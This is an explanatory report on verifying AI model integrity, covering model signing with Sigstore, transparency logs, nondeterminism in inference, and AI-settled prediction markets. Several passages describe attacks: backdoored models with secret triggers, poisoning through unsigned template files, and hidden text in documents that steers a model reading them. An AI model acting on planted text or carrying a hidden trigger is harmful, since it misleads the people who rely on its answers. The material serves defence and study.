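# What cryptographic and multi-party verification can guarantee about AI model integrity

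## What integrity means for an AI model, and the tools that claim to secure it

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which specifies how to combine those numbers with an input. Training determines the weights. Running the trained model on an input to get an output is called inference. Most users never have a copy of the weights. They send text to a company, the provider, get text back, and trust the provider about how it was produced.

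In computer security, integrity means that nobody has tampered with a computation or a message. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the overlap between cryptography and AI, expresses the user's basic worry as whether Output = Program(Input) actually holds. Cryptographers, chip makers, blockchain firms and auditors all offer ways to check this, but "verified" can mean at least five different things.

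### Five claims

- The file claim: this is the model file that the developer released.
- The input claim: this input came from the stated source.
- The inference claim: this output came from this model on this input.
- The training claim: the developer trained this model on the stated data, by the stated procedure.
- The quality claim: this model is safe, or accurate, or fair.

Suppose an insurer uses a model to set payouts from photographs of damaged cars. The insurer may run exactly the file that the developer released, and run it correctly, on a photograph that the claimant found on the internet. A proof that the payout followed from the photograph would be valid even though the photograph was fraudulent. Allen and colleagues therefore distinguish computational integrity, which concerns whether the computation was done correctly, from data integrity, which concerns whether its inputs are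 genuine. They also note that an oracle, a service that brings outside facts into a computation, can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York.

The training claim is about how the model was made, and the finished file contains no reliable record of that. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes proving that a training process took place from reporting a fingerprint of the final model. A fuller record would list the datasets and their versions, the training code, the software environment, settings such as the learning rate, the type of chip, and the start and end times. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers sign such a list and tie it to the exact bytes of the resulting file. This prevents anyone from attaching the record to a different model, but the developer can still put false information in the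 record, and the signature will still be valid.

Cryptography can only partly support the quality claim. *VeriLoRA* (2025) divides the field into verifiable inference, verifiable training and verifiable testing, where testing certifies a figure such as accuracy without revealing the model. A certified score is the inference claim repeated for each test question, with the results added up, so whether it means that the model is safe depends on the questions. Proofs of training have a similar gap. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) note in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that a developer can prove honest training and still end up with a biased model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes verifying what goals a developer trained a model to follow as an open problem.

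Ideally, a chain of proofs would cover every step from a model's data through its training to the answer a user sees. In 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no working example, only of proofs for separate steps.

### What y = f(W, x) hides

The inference claim has a tidy form: y = f(W, x), where W is the weights, x the input, y the output and f the computation that the architecture prescribes. In a hosted service the formula leaves out a good deal. A fuller version would be

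y = g( f(W, [s, d, x]; r, p, e) )

Here s is the system prompt, the instructions that the provider places before the user's text, and d is any documents that the service looks up. The seed r fixes the random choices, p is the numerical precision, and e is the hardware and serving software. The outer function g stands for filters that screen the result. A user sees only x and y. A proof covers only the statement that somebody chose to prove, so a provider could truthfully prove that the promised weights produced an answer without disclosing a system prompt that tells the model to recommend the provider's own products.

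A model can change while its name stays the same. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o markedly more flattering, and OpenAI rolled it back within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) uses the episode to argue that evaluations often attach to a label rather than a system. Ristea and Mavroudis then tested the most detailed identifier that OpenAI returned with its answers, a code for the configuration that served the request. Over two months they sent the same prompt, with the same seed and settings, to six model names and collected 69,600 codes. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no single code made up more than 18.8 per cent of the results for any name. The codes varied even for names containing a date, which OpenAI documents as fixed snapshots. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code depends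 on. A new code may not mean new weights, so a customer cannot use the code to tell whether the weights have changed.

Seed and precision cause a subtler problem because they can change a model's output even when the prompt stays the same. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the likeliest token instead, but the same prompt still often gives different text. This happens because computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the number format and the order of the additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it may differ too.

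Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, got different outputs from the same model, prompt and chip by switching between two common 16-bit formats. Recomputing the model's last layer in 32 bits whenever the top candidate tokens had close scores raised exact agreement by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of chip, but the benefit vanished once the chip handled eight or more requests together. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and finds that greedy decoding does not guarantee the same output across them, though 32-bit arithmetic helps a lot. A hosted model's output can also depend on other customers' requests, because providers run many users' requests as one batch. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the company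 Thinking Machines Lab blames this batching for most of the apparent randomness of hosted models.

So if a verifier reruns a request and gets a different text, that does not prove anyone cheated. The verifier must either allow some tolerance, which can also let some cheating go undetected, or make the provider fix all the hidden terms.

### Hashes, commitments, signatures and trees

The basic cryptographic tools are good at showing whether data has changed. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes. Finding two different inputs with the same fingerprint is infeasible, so if the hash of a downloaded file matches the published hash, the file is the published one.

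A commitment is a published value that fixes hidden data. It has to be binding, meaning that its owner cannot later open it to different data, and hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the data until then. A plain hash is binding but not reliably hiding. If a company publishes the plain hash of a secret model it claims is its own, anyone can hash the freely available models and check whether one matches. Mixing a long random string into the data before hashing prevents this.

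A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and a forger who has seen many signed messages still cannot sign a new one. In practice the developer signs the hash of a model file rather than the file itself. Signatures are small. *Merkle Tree Certificates*, a draft internet standard (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), gives 64 bytes for a current scheme and 2,420 bytes for one of the replacements that should withstand quantum computers.

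The remaining tool makes large files easier to check. A model file of 2^20 chunks (about a million) at 64 KB each comes to 64 GB, or about 34 billion weights at two bytes each. 64 KB is the target chunk size in the *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification*, which describes how the model-sharing site Hugging Face divides files for storage. Real chunks vary between 8 and 128 KB, so the figures for a real file would be less round. With a single hash of the whole file, checking one chunk would require fetching all 64 GB. A list with one hash per chunk would work, but the list alone would take up 32 MB.

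A Merkle tree lets a verifier check one chunk of a file without the hashes of all the others. The developer hashes every chunk, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, halving the number of hashes each round. For a file of about a million chunks, 20 rounds leave a single hash, the root, and the developer publishes or signs only that. To check a chunk, the verifier hashes it, asks for the neighbouring hash, and hashes the two together, then repeats this with each result until reaching the top. This takes one 32-byte hash per level, or 640 bytes for 20 levels. If the final result equals the root, the chunk belongs to the file. To pass this check after altering even one bit, a cheat would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

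In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling use the same construction for public logs of website certificates. In their example tree of seven entries, three hashes are enough to check the fourth entry. They warn that the tree does not prevent a log's operator from showing different roots to different people.

The chunks can also be numbers from a computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have a server commit in this way to all the intermediate numbers of one inference run. The client then opens a few of them along a random path and checks the arithmetic, which gives evidence about the computation based on a sample.

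### Proofs, sealed chips, ledgers and audits

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A provider can commit to its weights once and then attach to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. Soundness means that a false statement has only a negligible probability of passing. Anchuri and colleagues put the usual computing overhead at a thousandfold or more. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what could govern AI at the point of use, covers four vendors, none of which sells such proofs.

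A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip that isolates a computation from whoever owns the machine. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, about which software it loaded. Allen and colleagues report an overhead of under 7 per cent for one model with eight billion weights. This low overhead helps to explain why *ZK-SR117* (2026), a proposal for checking banks' lending models, calls trusted execution environments the dominant approach in industry today.

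A distributed ledger is a record that many computers keep in agreement, so that no single operator can quietly rewrite it. On a blockchain that runs programs, every participating computer repeats every step, and the record is public by default. These properties make such a blockchain poorly suited to running a large secret model but reasonable for storing a commitment to one.

In an outside audit, people the provider does not employ examine the model, its records or its behaviour, and report what they find. Auditors can assess the quality claim directly, but they cannot show on their own that the model customers use next month is the one they examined.

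### Who gains by cheating

Each tool protects somebody against somebody else, so the choice among them depends on who has a reason to lie.

| Party | What it can gain by cheating | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| User | A payout or decision based on a forged input; a doctored transcript that discredits the provider | Provider, and anyone who acts on the output |
| Provider | The difference in cost between the model it sells and the one it runs; a clean audit of a model that customers never meet | User, developer, auditor |
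| Developer | A better reported score; silence about copied data; hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off | Provider, user, state |
| Hardware owner | Other people's weights or prompts; payment for work not done | Developer, provider, user |
| Auditor | Repeat business from a satisfied client; trade secrets | Public, developer |
| State | A forbidden training run that goes unnoticed; rivals' secrets, collected during inspections | Other states |

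Providers have the most ordinary reasons to cheat. Balan and colleagues describe a customer who pays for one model and gets a cheaper one, with a drop in quality too small to detect manually. Anchuri and colleagues mention fairwashing, in which a provider serves a biased model to users but shows auditors an unbiased one. Companies that host someone else's open model can also cheat in other ways. Ristea and Mavroudis list removing safeguards, slanting outputs, and making responses needlessly long to earn more from customers who pay by the token.

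One company often fills several rows. When the same laboratory trains a model, serves it and owns the data centre, no outside party is involved who might notice a substitution. Developers and users also distrust each other. The developer will not give its weights to a user who wants to rerun a request, and the user may not want the provider to read a medical question. This need for secrecy rules out the simplest check, rerunning the computation, and is the reason for most of the tools above.

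### What a guarantee rests on

Some guarantees rest on mathematics. To forge a signature or prove a false claim, an attacker would have to solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve in a feasible time. These guarantees are the strongest available, and they hold even if the prover is dishonest. They are not absolute, since large quantum computers would break many signatures now in use. Allen and colleagues say that zero-knowledge proofs rely on cryptographic hardness alone. This is nearly right, but some proof systems also need a trusted party to generate their public starting values.

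A trusted execution environment's signature is also mathematically sound, but the verifier must trust that the signing key never left the chip, that the chip has no flaws, that the manufacturer built no backdoor, and that whoever houses the machine prevents physical tampering. The designers of current server chips gave up some protection against physical attack in return for speed and larger memory. Allen and colleagues also point out that nothing in the design would stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from issuing valid attestations together. Such collusion may be a remote worry for a private customer, but it is close to the main concern for a government checking a rival's data centre.

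Other guarantees hold only if enough participants are honest, and the threshold varies widely. A committee of oracles may tolerate dishonesty in just under a third of its members, whereas a referee who settles a dispute between two servers needs only one of them to be honest. Secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs, requires that the parties do not collude. The participants' independence matters more than their number, because ten servers under one owner provide no more protection than one.

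A penalty leaves cheating possible but tries to make it unprofitable. If a false answer earns the provider g, a check catches it with probability q, and a provider who is caught forfeits both the gain and a deposit S, called its stake, then cheating loses money on average when qS is greater than (1 − q)g. The deposit must therefore exceed g(1 − q)/q. If a cheaper model saves one cent per answer and a verifier checks one answer in a thousand, a deposit of ten dollars is enough. A provider who cheats on every answer then has a 63 per cent chance of being caught within a thousand answers and a 99 per cent chance within five thousand. But if a single answer decides a payment of a million dollars, the same rate of checking requires a deposit of almost a billion. Penalties are therefore suited to deterring a provider from cheating to save a little money on every request. They do little to deter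 a single lie that is worth a great deal, and nothing to deter a party from whom nobody can collect, such as a state.

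## Signed model files and public logs

The file claim is the easiest of the five to check, because anyone who downloads a model has the whole file and can hash it. The difficulty is knowing which hash to expect. Developers often release weights through a model hub such as Hugging Face. If the hub also displays the hash, anyone who can replace the file can replace the hash too.

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of what can go wrong. Researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let strangers upload files under other people's names. They also found more than a hundred pieces of malware on the site, where some accounts imitate the names of well-known organisations.

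### How a developer signs a model

In 2025 Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer, working through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), released software and a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. The developer's software hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the developer then signs. One signature therefore covers the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), so genuine weights paired with a different tokenizer would fail the check.

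Hashing takes most of the time. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues needed about one second to hash the 30 GB of Llama-3.1-8B, and 32 minutes for the 2.3 terabytes of Llama-3.1-405B, which did not fit in the machine's memory. Signing added roughly half a second. Checking a signature added about six thousandths of a second to the hashing time.

The user must also know whose key made the signature. Traditionally a developer guards one secret key for years and has to warn everybody if a thief gets it. Sigstore, an open-source project that began with ordinary software, replaces the long-lived key with a login:

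1. The developer's computer creates a new pair of keys, and the developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the login and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to the developer's identity, usually an e-mail address. The certificate typically expires after ten minutes.
3. The developer signs the manifest with the new secret key.
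4. The developer sends the signature, the certificate and the hash to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, and gets back a proof that the entry is in the log.

The developer can then throw the secret key away. A thief has no long-lived key to steal, but can still steal the developer's login.

### One download, check by check

IBM's *granite-4.1-8b* is a language model on Hugging Face. The 17.6 GB download includes four files of weights, several tokenizer files, a chat template that sets the format of conversations given to the model, and an 11 KB signature file. IBM's *Signature verification* lists the e-mail address users should expect for the signer and the login service, on IBM's own domain, that should have confirmed that address.

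- **Hashes.** The user's software hashes every file and compares the results with the manifest. This catches anyone who changed a weight or swapped the chat template, whether at the hub or on the way to the user.
- **Signature.** The software checks the signature on the manifest against the public key in the certificate. This catches an attacker who altered a file and then rewrote the manifest to match.
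- **Identity.** The software checks that Fulcio issued the certificate and that it names IBM's address and login service. An attacker can get a valid certificate for his own address and sign a tampered copy with it, and only this check will catch him. It depends on the user having entered the right address.
- **Log entry.** The software checks that the log recorded the signature while the certificate was still valid. This catches someone who got hold of an old signing key after its ten minutes were up. It also means that any signature the user accepts should be in a public record, where IBM can notice one that it did not make.

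IBM's command specifies the signer but not the model or version. If IBM signed an older model under the same address, the hub could serve that model instead, and every check would still pass. IBM calls the feature experimental.

The hash check also protects only the files the developer signed. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other auxiliary files, which developers commonly leave unsigned even when they sign the weights. Signing the entire bundle and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack.

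Users must also trust the parties who vouch for identities. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, an attacker who takes over Fulcio can issue certificates in anyone's name, and users will accept them. An attacker who takes over a developer's login can sign anything that developer is allowed to sign. If somebody is watching the log, the real developer can find out about either attack, but the log doesn't prevent them.

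NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* has users fetch a certificate from NVIDIA's website and check the signature against it. None of the steps involves a public log. This is simpler than using a log, but someone who stole NVIDIA's signing key could sign a file for a single victim, and the victim's check would not require any public record of that signature.

### How a log proves its own history

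A transparency log is a growing Merkle tree. The operator regularly signs a checkpoint, which contains the number of entries and the current root. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, just as a few neighbouring hashes show that a chunk belongs to a model file. For a log of a billion entries, the proof contains about 30 hashes and is just under a kilobyte.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose a monitor has recorded R4, the root of a log with four entries. When two more entries arrive, the operator hashes them together to get P, then hashes R4 with P to get the new root, R6. To prove consistency, the operator sends P to the monitor, who hashes R4 with P and checks that the result is R6. If the operator had deleted or altered the second entry, the old part of the tree would no longer hash to R4, and the operator could not find a P that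 produces the new root without breaking the hash function. Other log sizes may need a few more hashes, but the proof stays small.

Neither proof stops the operator from keeping two logs. In a split view, the operator shows a victim a history that contains a malicious entry and shows everyone else a history without it. For example, if an attacker controlled the log and had obtained a certificate in IBM's name, the victim would get a valid inclusion proof for a tampered model. IBM's staff, checking the log every day, would get valid consistency proofs for a log in which the tampered model's signature never appears.

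Public logging does not rule out split-view attacks, although Google claimed in its post announcing the signing library that it "ensures that split-view attacks are not possible". Sigstore's threat model lists these attacks, also called forks, among the things an attacker who controls a log can do. It assumes that several monitors compare what they see, and says that forks go undetected if the attacker controls the monitors too. An operator can never undo a fork, because every later root that the victim sees must extend the false history. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft standard for logs of messaging keys, therefore calls a forked view permanent and easy to detect. Detecting it still requires someone to compare the two versions.

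Independent parties called witnesses make this comparison routine. Each witness remembers the last checkpoint it signed for a log and, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains, signs a new one only after verifying a consistency proof from the old one. Users' software can then reject any checkpoint that too few witnesses have signed.

The protection depends on the threshold. If k of n witnesses must sign, two conflicting histories need 2k signatures between them. An honest witness will sign only one of the histories, so at least 2k − n witnesses must be dishonest. KTH, a Swedish university, gives an example policy for a log called Sigsum that requires signatures from two of three witnesses, so one dishonest witness is enough for a split view. The log and one of the witnesses share a domain name, and if the same organisation runs both, it could create a split view without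 an accomplice. Requiring all three signatures would prevent this, but then one witness going offline would stop everyone's checks.

Software can also miscount logs. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in versions of a Sigstore library before 1.2.0. Some users had set the library to require entries in several independent logs, but it did not count distinct logs, so one compromised log could satisfy the requirement.

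### Who signs

Some large developers now sign their models routinely. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. One example is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that the files came from NVIDIA's catalogue, but users must trust NVIDIA that they are the same files Meta released. IBM signs all released versions of its Granite 4.0 models, according to its *Granite 4 bets big on small models*.

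Kaggle, a hub owned by Google, has tried signing models automatically as people upload them, in what OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) calls a prototype. The hub vouches for the uploader's identity, which makes signing effortless but could let a dishonest hub sign as any of its users. Those signatures would still leave entries in Sigstore's log.

On Hugging Face, signing is optional and rare. Uploaders can sign their changes with their own keys, and Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that the site then shows a "Verified" badge. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found such signatures in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21 per cent. Meiklejohn and colleagues, drawing on that study and a later one, put the share below 2 per cent. The studies predate the OpenSSF format, so they do not count signatures like IBM's. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*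 (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to trust Hugging Face that the badge was accurate, although a signature is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

A signature offers protection only if someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, finds that producers such as NVIDIA sign their models, but that checking the signature at loading time is still a manual step.

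### Most home users run a different file

People who run a model on their own computer usually run a quantised copy, in which the weights are rounded to, say, four bits each to save memory. Often someone other than the developer does the rounding. The rounded file has a different hash, so the developer's signature on the original file does not cover it.

The converter could sign the new file, but this would only show who converted it, and a dishonest converter could sign a file with a backdoor. A better check is to repeat the conversion from the developer's signed weights and compare hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. None of the 198 they could assess recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion from the record alone. For comparison, automated tests can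 rebuild over 96 per cent of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, to the same bytes.

The zero is partly a product of the format, which has no field for the compiler and processor settings that affect rounding, so it does not show that the files are impossible to reproduce. Liu and Tsai tested four repositories that disclosed more than most. When they followed the published descriptions, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most common four-bit type. They then supplied two missing details, a compiler setting for floating-point arithmetic and, for some models, the precise rounding recipe for each part of the network. With these, seven of eight files came out identical to the last bit on ordinary PC processors. They also found a compiler setting that produced the same bytes on every platform they tried, with a negligible loss in the quality of the model's predictions. The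 obstacle is therefore mostly poor record-keeping, which converters could easily fix. But repeating the conversion would not expose a developer who had crafted the original weights to become harmful when rounded.

### Signed and still malicious

A signature shows who released a file but not whether the file is safe. In the best-known case, which involved ordinary software, attackers got into the build process of SolarWinds, a company that makes network-management tools, in 2020. SolarWinds then signed the tampered code and shipped it to customers. HiddenLayer notes that the malicious code went undetected for months, partly because it carried a valid signature. A transparency log would have shown only that SolarWinds had signed the code.

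HiddenLayer, which sells a model scanner, recommends scanning models as well as signing them. Scanning for malware in the files is sensible, although Meiklejohn and colleagues report that conventional antivirus tools often miss malicious models. People who rely on logs can also overlook the contents. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes checks on the log's operator from checking whether the entries are safe to rely on, and warns that users often do some of these checks and assume they have done them all.

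Signing also doesn't help someone who uses a model over the internet. Sharif points out in a draft proposal to the IETF that Sigstore covers stored files, not the outputs of a running service. The provider may have verified a signed file and then loaded a different one.

A developer who plants a backdoor can sign the result like any other model. The usual reply is that signing leaves evidence. If someone discovers two years later that the model leaks data in response to a secret trigger, anyone who kept the files and the signature can show that the developer's identity signed exactly those bytes, and when. Without a signature, the developer could blame the hub or a thief, and *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* lists this kind of denial among the risks of unsigned models. The log also makes it harder to target one customer with a special version, because the customer's software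 will check for a log entry, and others can notice an extra entry under the developer's name.

A Sigstore signature proves only that someone logged in as the developer, so the developer can still claim that somebody stole the login. But the log of signatures is public, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents it as a way for a company to catch a rogue insider who signs models in its name. The claim of a stolen login is much less convincing if the company didn't object to the log entry for two years.

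Attribution therefore works best against developers with something to lose. Slides from a 2024 talk published by IACR, an association of cryptographers, describe transparency as ultimately a matter of staking one's reputation. Unlike IBM, an anonymous uploader with a throwaway e-mail address has no reputation to lose and no customers who could sue. Attribution also helps only after someone discovers the harm, and a well-hidden backdoor may never be found.

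## A prediction market settled by an AI model on a blockchain

A transparency log can show who signed a model, but people have to act on what it shows. A blockchain can also move money, using programs called smart contracts that hold deposits and pay them out under fixed rules. Some developers want these programs to settle bets by querying an AI model about what happened in the news.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on a yes-or-no question about the future. A "yes" contract pays one dollar if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so a price of 30 cents suggests that traders see a chance of about 30 per cent. Polymarket is a prediction market that runs on the Polygon blockchain. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counts 435,672 markets that Polymarket had settled by mid-March 2026, with $54.4 billion wagered. On Polymarket, people propose the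 answers, and other people vote when somebody objects. Allen and colleagues sketch a version in which an AI model derives the answer from a newspaper headline.

### From the event to the payout

In March 2025 Polymarket's users were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump before April. If a model had settled that market, the path to the payout would have looked like this:

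1. The smart contract's author fixes the question, the news source and a commitment to the model, and the contract collects the bets. The ledger guarantees that nobody can later change these terms, or take the money in a way the contract does not allow. It does not guarantee that the terms are clear.
2. Ukraine agrees to a deal, or does not. The ledger holds no information about this.
3. A newspaper reports on the talks. The report may be wrong or late, and the ledger has no influence on that either.
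4. An oracle copies the headline onto the ledger. Everyone now sees the same text, in the same place in the order of entries, and nobody can remove it. Whether the text really came from the newspaper depends on the oracle.
5. Somebody runs the model on the headline, away from the ledger, and submits its answer. The ledger preserves the answer. But as Allen and colleagues point out, an entry stating that model X gave answer Z to input Y does not prove that anyone ran X.
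6. The contract pays the winners. The ledger guarantees that the contract follows its code and that no operator can shut a winner out. It also makes a mistaken payout as final as a correct one.

A headline is short enough to store on the ledger. But if the question calls for a photograph or a video, the oracle has to store the file with an outside service, and people can recheck the model's answer only while that service is available.

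### Why ten validators tolerate three liars

The computers that keep the ledger are called validators. Some may crash, and some may lie, for instance by telling half of the others that the model answered "yes" and the other half "no". Computer scientists call such arbitrary misbehaviour a Byzantine fault. When messages can arrive late, n validators can reach agreement despite f Byzantine faults only if n is at least 3f + 1, so ten validators can tolerate three faulty ones.

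The reason is a counting argument like the one for a log's witnesses. Three of the ten validators may never reply, so the rest cannot wait for more than seven signatures before they treat an entry as final. Two conflicting entries would need 14 signatures, so at least four validators would have to sign both. At most three are dishonest, and an honest validator never signs two conflicting entries, so both entries cannot become final. With nine validators, three of them dishonest, the others could wait for only six signatures. Two conflicting entries would then need 12, and the three dishonest validators could be the only ones who sign both. In general, if up to f of n validators may be dishonest, each entry needs n − f signatures, and any two sets of signers share at least n − 2f validators, which must be more than f.

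If four of the ten are dishonest, the guarantees fail. The four can help two conflicting entries reach seven signatures each, or refuse to sign so that nothing becomes final.

A public blockchain cannot give each computer one vote, because one person could run thousands. Proof-of-stake blockchains instead weight each validator's vote by the coins it has deposited. In the classical design, the system is then secure only if faulty or dishonest validators hold less than one third of the stake. A company that controls 40 per cent of the deposited coins can break the system, however many computers it spreads them over. Many such blockchains also take part of the deposit from a validator that signs two conflicting entries, a penalty that is easy to enforce because the two signatures prove the violation.

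No comparable proof exists for events outside the ledger. If the contract receives a false "yes" to a question about Ukraine, ten honest validators will agree on the wrong payout.

### Why the model runs somewhere else

Since every validator repeats every step of a smart contract, running a language model in one would be very expensive. A model with eight billion weights needs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, so reading a 1,000-token article takes about 16 trillion. If there were a thousand validators, each would have to repeat all of those operations and would need a copy of the weights. Allen and colleagues say that computing on a blockchain costs several orders of magnitude more than ordinary cloud computing.

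Validators must also get exactly the same result, but rounding differences between chips could give some "yes" and others "no" in a close case. Software can force identical arithmetic, though this usually makes the model run more slowly. Running the model on a public ledger would also reveal its weights.

The contract stores only a commitment to the model and accepts an answer from outside the blockchain. To check the answer, it can require a cryptographic proof, require an attestation from a sealed chip, or hold a deposit from whoever submits the answer and let others dispute the answer for a limited time. All three methods address whether the model produced this answer from this headline, but the headline itself may be unreliable.

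### What an oracle can prove about a headline

The source of a web page is hard to prove. When a browser loads a newspaper article over a secure connection, the browser and the website share a secret key that protects the data in transit. The reader knows that the article came from the newspaper but cannot prove this to anyone else, because he could have written the article himself and protected it with the same key.

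Oracles solve this by keeping the whole key away from anyone who might want to forge the page. An oracle can fetch the page inside a trusted execution environment, which signs what it received. Alternatively, the user and the oracle can split the key, so that the user cannot forge anything before committing to the data. Another method takes less computation and routes the user's connection through the oracle, which can observe the encrypted data, but an attacker who can redirect internet traffic may defeat it. For a public news page, oracles often use a committee of servers that each fetch the page and combine their results, which works if fewer than about a third of the servers are malicious.

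Ari Juels, who co-edited the survey, is chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, which sells oracles. The survey nevertheless makes clear that oracles prove only where data came from, so if the newspaper was wrong, the oracle passes on the error.

Even a true and authentic document may not settle a bet. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) describes a market on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026, with more than $60 million in trading. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May, but disclosed this in an official filing on 1 June. Some traders argued that the sale had happened in time, but Polymarket replied that nothing had confirmed it by the deadline. Both sides accepted the same facts, so an authenticated copy of the filing would not have ended the argument. An AI model asked for a yes or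 no would still have given one, and the contract would have paid out on that answer.

Larger markets have had similar trouble. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports a dispute over whether an interim agreement met a requirement of "permanent" peace. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market with over $200 million in trading on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. He appeared in a dark jacket and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether that was a suit.

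It would help if a model could flag such questions before anyone bets on them. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had later ended in a dispute. The best model identified which markets were disputed with 57 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They conclude that disputes come mainly from events and conflicting reports rather than from unclear rules. This seems too strong, since the disputes over the peace deal and the suit were both about a single word. The models may just have been bad at spotting which word would matter.

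### Text written to mislead the model

So far nobody has tried to deceive the model, but a bettor has an obvious reason to. Allen and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose bank statement contains text that a loan officer cannot see but a model reads, which makes the model overestimate the applicant's savings. They argue that oracles help because an applicant who must supply the statement directly from the bank's website has little chance to alter it.

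That works well for a bank, whose customers don't write its web pages, but less well for news, because outsiders contribute to many of the pages where news appears. A page may carry readers' comments or quote a company's announcement, and users write almost everything on social media. Text planted there can steer the model even when every technical guarantee holds and the page is authentic, the model is the promised one, and the computation is correct. Fixing the model in advance stops the provider from swapping it, but also gives an attacker who has a copy plenty of time to test misleading text.

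Allen and colleagues describe a long cycle in which researchers proposed defences and attackers broke each in turn. The most robust defence so far is training models on misleading inputs, which takes a lot of computation and does not carry over well to new kinds of attack. Restricting the contract to headlines from a few newspapers is cruder but probably more useful, because few people can write headlines for those newspapers.

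### Judges with money on the result

Polymarket currently relies on people rather than an AI model to judge outcomes, through a service called UMA. Somebody proposes an answer and puts up a bond, which was $750 in the mineral-deal market. If nobody objects within a set time, the answer stands. If a dispute goes to a vote, the holders of UMA's digital token decide, with votes in proportion to their tokens. They vote secretly, then reveal their choices, and those in the minority pay a penalty.

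Traders bet about $7 million on the mineral deal. According to CoinDesk (2025), the price of "yes" rose from 9 to 100 per cent between 24 and 25 March, although the two governments had reached no official agreement. UMA's voters settled the market as "yes". Crypto Valley Journal reports that one holder used 25 per cent of the voting power. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* describes the vote as an attack by a "whale", or very large holder. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but gave no refunds.

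A quarter of the votes is not enough to win. Even if a simple majority was enough, at least a third of the remaining votes had to go the same way. Some of those voters may have believed that "yes" was right. But voters are penalized for being in the minority, so they also have a reason to vote as they expect others to, and a known large holder makes it easier to guess how others will vote. The ballot is secret until the end, but UMA's voters argue openly on the chat service Discord beforehand. CoinDesk reports that many users suspected manipulation, but their suspicion is weaker than evidence that the whale had bet on "yes".

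A Wall Street Journal analysis from May 2026, republished by Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, gives better evidence on conflicts of interest. The analysis covered the previous year and linked at least 60 per cent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the disputed bet, which UMA's rules allow. The ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes.

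A voter with a bet may still vote honestly, particularly if the bet was on the right answer, and the analysis does not show how many disputes were decided wrongly. Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, says it has never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints come from traders who lost. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reports on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

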